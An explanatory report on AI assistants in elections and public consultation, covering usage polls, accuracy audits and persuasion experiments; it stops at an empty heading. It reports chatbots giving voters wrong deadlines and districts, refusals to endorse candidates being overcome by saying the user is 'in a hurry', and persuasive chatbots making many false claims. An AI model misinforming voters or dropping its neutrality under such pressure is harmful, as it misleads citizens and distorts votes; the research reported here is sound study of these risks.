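# AI Assistants in Voting, Petitioning and Public Consultation

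## How do AI assistants come between citizens and public decisions?

An AI assistant, or chatbot, is a product built on a large language model that answers questions and writes text on request. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People ask them when a registration deadline falls, which candidate to prefer, and how to word a petition or a comment on a proposed regulation. Some government offices have begun to use the same kind of software to read what the public sends in. Assistants can therefore be involved at several points between what a person thinks and what a government does, and their influence differs at each point.

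Before the 2026 primary in Los Angeles County, Mia Taylor photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude at first declined, according to *Who should I vote for?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Taylor, who describes herself as a liberal Democrat, then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with strategic voting. Claude linked to voter guides and described each race. Taylor wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two in the mayoral race, so Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the city council member Nithya Raman.

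Suppose the same voter comes back a week later and asks Claude to write her comment on a federal agency's proposed rule on overtime pay. This second request is invented, but *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten years of US rulemaking, notes that language models have begun to help citizens draft comments.

### Four roles

Taylor needed some plain facts, and in supplying them the assistant acts as an informant. *AI and Elections* (2026), a test of ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries by States United, a US group that works on elections, covers fairly typical questions whose answers an election office could check: how to register, where to vote, when the primary is, how mail voting works, who is running, and how officials count the votes.

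The question "Who do I vote for here?" has no single correct answer, so an assistant that responds to it is giving advice. That advice can be limited to comparing candidates. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through the midterm ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot said it should not tell him how to vote but could investigate candidates on criteria he chose. In practice, comparing candidates can amount to recommending one. Chris Johnson, a libertarian-minded Republican in Atlanta interviewed by The Philadelphia Inquirer, asked ChatGPT which candidate in the Georgia primary was the most libertarian. It resisted, so he told it to go by voting history, and it suggested Brad Raffensperger, who was running for governor. ChatGPT was comparing candidates on the user's own criterion,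 but for someone who has already decided to back the most libertarian candidate, the result is also a recommendation. Assistants can go wrong both in supplying facts and in giving advice. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported on the eve of the midterms that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

The assistant drafts the overtime comment for the citizen. A voter can ignore an assistant's advice, and nobody else sees it, but a draft like this goes to an official under the citizen's name. The official cannot tell which arguments came from the citizen and which came from the model.

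In the fourth role, the AI reads what citizens submit. Spangher and colleagues count at least seven US federal agencies that report using AI tools to help analyse comments. One model may thus write a comment that another sorts and summarises, and the people sending and receiving it may each have read only part of it.

### What a vote, a signature and a comment each do

Election officials count votes without asking for reasons, so a ballot cast after twenty hours of reading counts the same as one cast on a whim. An assistant can affect a vote only by influencing the voter's thinking beforehand, and it cannot give that voter a second ballot.

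A petition also depends on how many people sign it, but they are signing a specific text, usually written by someone else. An assistant that drafts the petition shapes a single document that thousands of people may endorse unchanged. The signatures are still evidence of public support as long as real people chose to add them.

Comments on a proposed rule differ from votes and petitions because they are meant to give the agency facts and reasons it may lack. One nurse who explains why a staffing rule would fail on night shifts can matter more than a thousand people who write that they dislike it. An assistant is therefore closest to the substance of a person's contribution when it writes a comment, since it may supply the reasons the agency wanted from the public.

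The US procedure is called notice-and-comment rulemaking. Congress passes a statute and leaves much of the detail to an agency. The agency publishes a proposed rule and invites anyone to send in "data, views, or arguments". After considering the comments, it publishes a final rule, which may differ from the proposal. Courts read the Administrative Procedure Act, the law behind the process, as requiring the agency to respond to significant comments and explain its rule, and they have overturned rules that lacked an explanation. The proposal, comments and final rule make up a public file called the docket. Many governments outside the United States also publish proposals and invite written responses, under their own rules.

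Spangher and colleagues collected 42.3 million comments to 44 agencies from 2016 to 2026. About 30.6 million of them went to the Federal Communications Commission, including about 25 million to a single 2017 docket on internet regulation. Many of those 25 million came from mass comment campaigns, in which an organisation hands out a template and people submit it with few or no changes.

The same researchers examined whether the reasons in comments have any effect by matching individual claims in comments to individual provisions in rules. Where an agency had added a provision to the final rule, they judged that the agency took wording directly from 26% of the matching comments. Where it had modified a provision, the share was 10.8%. A language model assigned the labels, and human checkers confirmed 80% of a sample of 70. Shared wording also cannot prove that a comment caused the change, since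 the agency may have arrived at the same phrase another way. Still, the figures are consistent with officials using at least some of what people write.

### What shapes an assistant's answer

Several things Taylor could not see shaped Claude's first reply to her. The underlying model had learned from an enormous body of text. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, reviews research that found the choice of that text affects political answers. In post-training, developers then use examples and rewards to shape the model's manner and values. The Philadelphia Inquirer attributes Claude's initial refusal to this kind of training. Some researchers have found that exposing a model to diverse viewpoints during post-training can lead it to summarise several positions instead of taking one.

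The system prompt comes later and is much easier to change. It is a set of standing instructions that an assistant's operator puts before every conversation, and the operator can rewrite it without retraining the model. Metaxa and Engler describe the companies as inconsistent in disclosing such changes.

For anything recent, the assistant may search the web and compose an answer from the user's question and the text it finds, so the answer depends on which pages turn up. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter on technology and elections, points out that several major news organisations block AI companies from collecting their articles, which leaves more room for publishers who do not. Campaign strategists have also noticed, and some now publish more material in formats that chatbots handle well, such as bullet points. AI companies have themselves narrowed the sources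 for questions about voting procedure. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that ChatGPT would use information from the nonpartisan organisation Democracy Works on registration, deadlines and polling places from that autumn. Anthropic, also in partnership with Democracy Works, has Claude send people with such questions to TurboVote.

An assistant's answers can also depend on what it has been told about the user. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory feature in 2024, and its main competitors followed. These features store details such as a person's location, job, preferences and earlier chats, and carry them into new conversations. Even without stored memory, the assistant's input includes everything the person has typed so far in the conversation. Taylor's second question made her politics clear, and Claude based its advice on them.

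For these reasons, and because models have some random variation built in, two people can type the same question and get different answers, as can one person on two different days. Adam Johnson recalled an earlier conversation in which ChatGPT had refused to discuss politics. The company may have changed the model or its instructions since then, or Johnson may have worded the question differently, but outsiders cannot tell which. States United documented a clearer case in Google's AI summaries on election questions, which averaged 224.5 words in late January 2026. From about 2 February many of them shrank to a nine-word line above a list of links, and on some later days the summaries came back. A team at MIT is studying how election answers vary from user to user, but its members told Hsu (*Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*) that it was too early to draw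 definitive conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy.

### How many people use assistants for politics

Published estimates run from a few per cent to nearly half the population. Much of the spread comes from what the pollsters asked.

In May 2026, Anchor Change and the Rainey Center found that 9% of US voters had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or to make a decision as a voter. In the same month, 15% of registered voters said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). It is possible that more people expected to use AI this way than had ever done so, but people can also easily say they are likely to do something and then not do it. Caucus AI's summary describes these respondents as voters who "plan to" seek information from chatbots, and later as voters who "will",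 although they had said only that they were likely to.

Wording does not explain all the differences between polls. Metaxa and Engler cite a February 2026 poll in which 39% of US voters were very or somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections. That is more than double the Caucus AI figure for what looks like nearly the same question. Differences in sampling or in the other options offered probably account for part of the gap.

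Estimates of use also depend on the frequency a survey asks about. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports that 11% of US adults get information about the government from a chatbot at least once a day, and another 11% at least once a week. Pew Research Center (2026) set no minimum frequency and found that 13% use chatbots for news. In a Gallup poll reported in Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026), only 7% said they relied on AI a great deal or a fair amount for news and information. A March poll cited by Metaxa and Engler used a looser measure and found that 46% get news from AI "at least occasionally". Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports that 56% of adults never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which implies that 44% do. But Verasight asked people why they did so and listed "never" among the answers, which may have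 led some people who hardly ever do it to give a reason.

Figures on chatbot use also depend on whether they are percentages of chatbot users or of a wider population. After the UK general election of July 2024, researchers found that as many as 32% of chatbot users had used one for information relevant to their vote. The UK's AI Security Institute gives the same result as 13% of eligible voters. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), the paper reporting the result, says only that the 13% "may have" done so. Journalists and advocates can easily confuse the two bases. NPR writes that 42% of chatbot users search for information with them, while States United, drawing on the same Pew research, says about four in ten adults do. Since only about half of adults use chatbots, the first reading would cover roughly half as many people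 as the second.

British polls from 2026 give higher figures than most American ones, partly because some of the British polls count AI search. The think tank Demos found that 20% of UK adults had used a chatbot or an AI search service for information on the May elections (reported by Local Government Lawyer; fieldwork details in Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation*). *How AI is shaping elections* (Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen, 2026) found a similar 20.3% for chatbots alone, but 93% of its sample had used a chatbot before, so the sample may lean towards people who are comfortable with the technology. In Scotland, *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) found that 71% of respondents never used chatbots for election purposes.

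| Source | Population and date | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 1,036 US adults, 29 July–10 August 2026 | Get information about the government from a chatbot at least daily | 11% |
| AP-NORC | Same poll | Go to a chatbot first to check midterm news | 4% |
| Semafor (Gallup poll) | US adults, May 2026 | Rely on AI a great deal or a fair amount for news and information | 7% |
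| Anchor Change | US voters, May 2026 | Ever used AI tools to learn about politics or decide as a voter | 9% |
| Caucus AI | 1,892 US registered voters, 5–10 May 2026 | Very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about 2026 candidates | 15% |
| Verasight | 1,000 US adults, 6–16 March 2026 | Never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics | 56% |
| Metaxa and Engler (poll they cite) | Americans, March 2026 | Used AI to understand politics at least rarely | 39% |
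| Metaxa and Engler (poll they cite) | US voters, February 2026 | Very or somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections | 39% |
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, 17–23 February 2026 | Use chatbots for getting news | 13% |
| Local Government Lawyer (Demos poll) | 2,005 UK adults, 30 April–6 May 2026 | Used a chatbot or AI search service for information on the May elections | 20% |
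| Yousefi and colleagues | 2,137 UK adults, 2026 | Use chatbots to find political information | 20.3% |
| Luxton and colleagues | Respondents in Scotland, week before the May 2026 election | Never used chatbots for election purposes | 71% |
| AI Security Institute | 2,499 people in the UK, July 2024 | Used conversational AI for information relevant to their vote (share of eligible voters) | 13% |

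The American polls in the table were all taken almost three months or more before the midterms of 3 November 2026, so they record habits and expectations from before the last stretch of the campaign. They also mostly miss people who see AI answers without looking for them. In the Caucus AI poll, 62% of registered voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, and States United reports that 60% of US adults read the AI summaries above search results. Many of these people would probably tell a pollster that they had used Google, without mentioning AI.

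Far fewer people report asking for help with the vote itself. Yousefi and colleagues found that 4.5% of their UK respondents had used AI to help decide whom to vote for, though 14.1% were open to it. In Scotland the figure was 7%, rising to 13% among those aged 16 to 24. Verasight asked Americans only whether they would be comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a midterm candidate, and 37% said they would.

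## How good are the answers voters get from chatbots?

The way to judge a chatbot's answer depends on what the voter asked. An election office can confirm or correct a registration deadline. A list of candidates may name only real people and still omit half the field. No office can mark a recommendation such as "vote for Karen Bass" right or wrong, but researchers can check whether a chatbot recommends the same few parties to everyone. Auditors tested all these kinds of answers in 2025 and 2026, and those about voting procedure were generally the best.

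### Registration, deadlines and ballots

States United questioned ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries in two rounds and checked the answers against official state election sites. It counted any answer with a false statement as inaccurate. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of 281 ChatGPT answers and 6.9% of 216 Google answers were inaccurate. In January and February 2026, none of 402 answers were inaccurate.

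Differences between the two rounds may explain part of this apparently large improvement. The first round covered three questions in six states, and the second covered more questions in three states. Google also switched from summaries to bare lists of links partway through the second round, and a nine-word response contains almost nothing that could be false. ChatGPT's clean record is more impressive because it was still writing full answers, but it mentioned the state's election site in only 39.4% of them. The figure was 88.2% for questions about the nearest polling place, which States United attributes to ChatGPT being unable to look up a voter's precinct itself.

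Chatbots did worse on a harder test. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies disinformation, asked six models 15 voter questions for each of ten states in June 2026, in English and in Spanish. They wrote a full answer to each question beforehand. A language model flagged possible problems, and seven analysts then graded the responses. An answer failed if it was false or outdated, or if it was basically correct but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or lose a ballot. Of the English answers, 29% failed, and 12% were false or outdated. In Spanish, 45% failed, and omissions accounted for most of the difference.

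OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete English answers 89% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did so 84% of the time. The other four models, from Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, scored between 61% and 66%. States United had tested only products from OpenAI and Google, which may partly explain why it found so few problems. De la Fuente and colleagues also chose states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so they warn against treating their figures as a national average.

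Many of the errors came from outdated rules. Arizona used to give voters five business days after a federal election to confirm a signature that officials could not match, but a temporary law made it five calendar days for 2026. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline at least once. Counting from election day, 3 November, a voter who relied on it would have thought they had until 10 November, when the real deadline was 8 November.

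Models also did better when the question named the rule. Utah asks mail voters for four digits of identification, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. Models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers when asked directly about this. A voter who has never heard of the requirement can only ask a broader question about voting by mail. Of 36 answers to broader questions, nine mentioned the four digits, and only four of those also mentioned the signature check.

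The models handled false claims about elections better than questions about deadlines. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions about topics such as noncitizen voting and tampered voter rolls, the models refuted the claim in 91% of English answers and affirmed it in about 1%. The researchers think this is because journalists have already debunked the well-known claims at length. They caution that the result may not hold for new or very local rumours.

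A test from the last weeks of the campaign found problems on a similar scale. The consultancy Dewey Square Group put real voter questions to seven chatbots in a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report by McQue that drew on the study. In October, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into going to vote on the wrong day. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one in three voting questions, Microsoft's Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten.

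Anthropic objected that part of the research used its API, the interface for programmers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. De la Fuente and colleagues also reached five of their six models through an API, so Anthropic's objection would apply to most of their results too. Both teams found ChatGPT well ahead of Claude.

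In Britain, the think tank Demos found factual errors in 34.1% of chatbot answers about elections, according to Local Government Lawyer. The errors included a wrong election date and an invented expenses scandal. One of the five services Demos tested was Replika, a companion chatbot that few people would use to look up a polling day, and including it may have raised the average error rate.

### Candidates and districts

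Lists of candidates go out of date more quickly than voting rules. When States United asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers, and Google's summaries did so in 44.4%. In Arizona, which had at least nine declared candidates, every list was incomplete. Filing was still open there, so the question would probably have been easier to answer by the autumn.

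Close to the election, the Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides to addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). In 48% of cases, the chatbot did not say which congressional district the address was in. When it did, it was wrong 22% of the time. This means about 11% of all the guides named the wrong district and about 41% named the right one.

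In the news article *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, Wilkins (2026) reported the test under the line "A nearly 48-percent error rate", although the 48% were omissions. The distinction affects which chatbot looks best. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity gave the fewest wrong districts, but only because they usually named no district. Wilkins also cites a late-October Pew survey in which 8% of US voters said they had asked a chatbot for election information, which limits how many people could have seen such errors.

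Some mistakes were more serious than a wrong district. ChatGPT added a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri. Claude presented candidates for Wyoming's state treasurer and schools superintendent as opponents for the US Senate. Schaul and Duncan traced ChatGPT's wrong district for Burke County, Georgia, to an error on a small website that labels much of its content as AI-generated and whose owner calls himself "just a guy with a laptop". OpenAI and Anthropic had already announced their partnerships with Democracy Works, but these did not prevent significant errors.

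### How 90% of election answers can fail

*Introducing NewsBench*, published in May by the start-up Forum AI, puts the chance of a materially flawed answer to a question about the midterms at 90%. Forum AI, whose chief executive, Campbell Brown, used to run news partnerships at Meta, gave 3,136 prompts on news and public affairs to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. AI judges marked the 12,542 responses. The company had adjusted the judges until they agreed with a bipartisan group of experts 86% of the time.

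An answer failed if it had a problem with accuracy, political bias or its choice of sources. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star, reports that nearly 36% of election answers had a factual error. About 10% passed every check, and the remaining 54% or so had no factual error that the judges detected but failed on bias or sources.

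Those 54 are hard to reconcile with Forum AI's other results. Across all topics, almost a quarter of responses failed the neutrality check and about 15% cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. Adding those rates to the 36% gives only about 76%, not 90%, even if no answer failed in two ways. Either election answers did far worse than average on bias and sources, or the source check also penalised something more common, such as the commercial websites that appeared in over 45% of responses. Forum AI's announcement doesn't give separate bias and source rates for election questions, so the 90% is difficult to interpret.

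Forum AI's 36% error rate covers answers on "voting-relevant topics", among which it counts Iran, the economy and AI, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots are wrong about how to vote. The audits of voting procedure are a better guide to how accurately chatbots answer questions about matters such as registration deadlines.

| Audit | Chatbots | Material | Who judged | What counted as a failure | Result |
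|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United, second round | ChatGPT, Google AI summaries | 402 answers, three states | Researchers | Any false statement | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Six models | 1,800 answers to voter questions, ten states | Seven analysts, after a check by a language model | False, outdated or incomplete | 29% in English, 45% in Spanish |
| Bot Mutiny (Dewey Square Group study) | Seven chatbots | Answers on voting logistics, October 2026 | Researchers | Wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
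| Schaul and Duncan | Six chatbots | More than 3,000 voter guides | The Washington Post | Wrong congressional district, where the guide named one | 22% |
| Forum AI | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok | 12,542 responses on all topics | AI judges | Factual error, bias or poor sources | 90% on elections |

### From refusal to recommendation

NPR also tested how firmly chatbots decline to recommend candidates. Its reporters asked Meta AI, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini about New York races from governor to state assembly. They posed as a liberal who cared about abortion rights, a conservative who opposed gun regulation and an independent who worried about the cost of living. All five chatbots declined at first. Saying the user was "in a hurry" overcame most of the refusals, and after two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini had given lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative.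 None gave the independent a list. The stated preference may have mattered more than the hurry, because abortion and guns clearly separate the two parties, while politicians of every kind promise to bring down prices.

The Dewey Square Group researchers call such answers "leaky refusals". According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI replied that the experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations in one week of September.

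Voters can unintentionally get past a chatbot's refusal to endorse a candidate. Mia Taylor did so before the Los Angeles mayoral primary, in an exchange with Claude that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted from The New York Times. Claude could link to progressive groups' guides without endorsing anyone. But once she wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, the remaining question was tactical, and Claude answered it by naming Karen Bass.

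Whether that was good advice depended on a forecast. Two candidates would advance, so both Bass and Nithya Raman had to beat Pratt to keep him out. Taylor's vote would help most if it went to whichever of them was more likely to finish behind him. Bass and Raman did both advance, but that does not prove Claude chose the right one. Tactical advice can be poor even when its facts about the candidates are correct, so a fact-checking audit would not catch it.

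Robert Siebelink, a Democrat in Corona, California, faced 61 candidates for governor. He uploaded his ballot and asked Claude which candidates best fitted his values. After narrowing the choice to Xavier Becerra and Tom Steyer, he asked Claude how to vote strategically and settled on Becerra. He completed the whole ballot in less than half an hour.

A chatbot can match candidates to a voter's values only if the candidates have made their positions public. Even in a US Senate race, ChatGPT told Adam Johnson, the West Virginia voter whom NPR interviewed, that Rachel Fetty Anderson had published less detailed material on immigration, so it had avoided attributing standard Democratic positions to her. That was a careful answer, but it left Johnson with less information about her than about the other side. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The New York Times that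 current tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. David Rand, who studies AI persuasion at Cornell, got round the problem in a school board election by uploading an hour-long video of a candidate forum and asking which candidate best matched his values.

Around the 2026 Danish election, Stephanie Brandl and two colleagues tested whether chatbots favour some of the country's many parties, as the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) describes. They built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a newspaper-style policy quiz, then asked several models to recommend parties. The models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some never ranked the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first, even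 though a voter based on a party's candidate should usually match that party. The team gave the models no background information, so the results reflect what they had learned in training. An assistant that searches the web might do better.

BBC Wales reporters posed as voters before the May 2026 election to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, and asked chatbots how they should vote. *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election* (Summer) reports that several gave inaccurate and confusing details. According to CARE (2026), a Christian charity, the reporters also asked for factual information, and the chatbots were ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude, Gemini and Grok. A spot check like this can show that voters may get bad answers, but not how often.

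### Different users, different days

Most of these audits record one answer to each question from a chatbot that has no information about the person asking. De la Fuente and colleagues ran each prompt once and found the same model getting an issue right in one answer and wrong in another. States United tried to measure personalisation by signing in to a Google account with a history of reading election-sceptic sites. All 79 responses from that account came after Google had switched to showing only links, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the account from that of the new format.

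A much larger study covered the 2024 presidential race. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) describes how the team put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost every day from July to November. Some questions asked how well particular adjectives fitted each candidate. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, Biden's scores fell for almost every adjective except "incompetent". Harris's scores rose for "charismatic" and "compassionate", and Donald Trump's rose for "competent" and "trustworthy". News events may have caused these shifts, though the researchers note that other things were changing too.

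Answers also changed, to varying degrees, when the user added a line such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". The researchers see a trade-off, because adapting to what it learns about a user makes an assistant more helpful but less neutral. Sarah Cen, the lead author, suggests that assistants start with a fairly generic answer and refine it during the conversation. The models were from 2024, and the size of the effects may well have changed since.

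Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III, the researchers behind MIT's project on the 2026 midterms, are still working out how to analyse their data with statistical rigour. Hsu reports that Berinsky already advises voters to be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

### Compared with what?

A voter may learn something even from a flawed answer, so finding out whether chatbots inform voters requires testing voters as well as auditing answers. In an experiment during the 2024 election, 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas used either a chatbot that drew on Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia, or whatever source they preferred. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that the chatbot group expressed a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party, and chose candidates who better fitted their policy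 preferences. People who intend to vote do not always do so, however. Participants rated the chatbot as trustworthy and unbiased, according to *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), but such ratings cannot establish that it was accurate.

Semra Sevi of the University of Toronto and colleagues measured knowledge directly in three experiments with nearly 2,900 people under 35 who belonged to no party (Macdonald, 2026). Their chatbot discussed each person's own priorities and took its answers from party platforms, speeches and voter guides. Understanding of where the parties stood rose by about 13 percentage points on the issues people cared about and by about 4 points on other issues. The chatbot had little effect on party preference or voting intention. Sevi suspects that polarisation put some participants off both parties. They may also have learned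 what the parties stood for and liked neither. Other experiments have tested chatbots built to persuade.

In both projects, the researchers chose the chatbot's sources. Their results are good evidence that conversation can teach people about an election, but much weaker evidence about a general assistant, which may use a website run by one man in Georgia as a source.

A fair comparison also depends on what the voter would otherwise have done. Rikki Powers, a Democrat in Baltimore, told The New York Times that he had spent about 20 hours researching his previous vote and one hour this time, using Claude's summary and checking some of its links. His alternative was his own careful reading, so he may have lost something by relying on Claude. Siebelink had felt overwhelmed by his ballot before he turned to Claude, and might otherwise have left some races blank or guessed. Velez similarly points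 out that most voters will never spend hours at the county clerk's office.

Using a chatbot instead of searching the web may make little difference to voters. The UK's AI Security Institute found that conversational AI raised political knowledge about as much as self-directed internet search. Velez says that a year earlier he would have recommended search over a chatbot, but that AI tools are becoming more accurate. Search and AI tools are also becoming harder to separate, since Google often puts an AI summary above its results.

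The official answer to a question about a deadline is usually easy to find online, and it comes from the office that enforces the deadline. A chatbot saves voters little time on such questions, and a mistake can keep them from voting. Assistants are probably best used here to find the official page.

The obvious alternative to a chatbot for voting recommendations is a voting advice application, which gives everyone the same questionnaire and compares their answers with recorded party positions. Its makers can therefore check its matches, while nobody outside the AI companies can check a chatbot's in the same way. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues found that using a voting advice application in the 2024 UK general election shifted party preferences towards the advice and affected vote choices. A meta-analysis of 22 studies, which *The "opinion matching effect" (OME)* summarises, found higher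 turnout and modest gains in knowledge. But the applications tend to attract educated people who already follow politics, as Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters* points out, while many others already have a chatbot on their phone.

The Stanford team plans to compare VoteMate, a nonpartisan assistant that works from a voter's own ballot, with the other tools people use to learn about elections. In a parallel audit, the team will compare VoteMate with leading general-purpose models on accuracy, neutrality and which election questions each will answer.

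## How much can a chatbot change a voter's mind or behaviour?

Most research on persuasion by chatbots uses the same kind of survey experiment. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as that the federal minimum wage should rise to $15 an hour. Researchers then randomly assign some of them to talk with a chatbot instructed to argue one side, and the others to a control activity, such as a chat about a non-political subject. A few minutes later, everyone rates the statement again. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike on average, so the difference between their average final ratings is the persuasion effect. If the chatbot group averages 58 on a 100-point scale and the control group averages 50, the effect is 8 points.

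Such an experiment measures how much opinions change after a persuasive conversation. The researchers pick the topic, pay people to discuss it and tell the chatbot what to argue, so the experiment cannot show how often voters have conversations like that in ordinary life.

### Opinions on candidates and policies

Two large studies of this kind appeared in December 2025. In one, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature, Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Each participant talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that campaigned for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the model to be respectful and stick to facts. Participants knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature's press release.

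People who talked with a chatbot supporting the other side's candidate moved towards that candidate by at most four points out of 100. Reports differ on which chatbot had the larger effect. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports a shift of almost four points for the pro-Trump chatbot and 2.3 for the pro-Harris one. The conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote, and the effects were weaker a month later.

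The team repeated the experiment with 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland before those countries' 2025 elections. There, a chatbot arguing for the less favoured candidate moved opinion by roughly 10 points. Americans had had years to make up their minds about Trump, which may explain much of the difference.

The other study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* and covered policies. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations spanned 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, while one told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Some techniques that human campaigners use, such as framing an argument around the listener's moral values, did worse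 than the simple instruction.

Tailoring arguments to the individual, using a participant's views and, in some versions, personal details such as age and party, increased the effect by less than half a point on average. Training made a bigger difference. The researchers built a second model to predict how convincing a reply would be, generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This increased the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o from 2024. An organisation with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without going through a large AI company or its safeguards.

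GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than through a 200-word message it had written. About 36% to 42% of the chats' effect remained after a month.

### Many claims, some of them false

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Chatbots tended to be more persuasive under instructions that led them to make more claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. This is a correlation, but it helps explain why asking the chatbots for facts worked so well.

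Telling the models to concentrate on information also made them less accurate. An automated fact-checker, which the team had compared with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the model was told to concentrate on information and 78% under other instructions. The same instruction raised the model's claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25. David Rand, an author of both studies, told Science News that anyone who needs a very large number of facts will eventually run out of good ones.

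The false claims do not seem to explain why the chatbots were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it produced more falsehoods but was no more convincing. Making a chatbot more truthful would therefore not necessarily make it less persuasive. As Rand said in AIhub's account, an argument made entirely of accurate claims can still mislead by leaving things out.

In all three countries in the Nature study, chatbots campaigning for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others. In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in models' knowledge. Two campaigns could therefore mislead voters to different degrees even if they used the same model and gave it the same instruction to be truthful.

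### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Human campaigners persuade people too, so the effect of a chatbot partly depends on whom it replaces. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several AI models with elite debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In written conversations with members of the public, the AI was still more persuasive than the debaters by 4.6 percentage points, and more persuasive than the canvassers by 5.9.

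The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters used more facts afterwards but remained 4.1 points behind.

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters seems to come from its speed. A typical AI reply had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters. The advantage may therefore not carry over to a doorstep or a phone call, where a listener can't take in 300 words in a second. The platform also blocked copying and pasting, so the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text, which a real campaign volunteer might do.

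Most of the effect had faded five to ten months later. Among people who answered a follow-up survey, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Getting people to sign a petition

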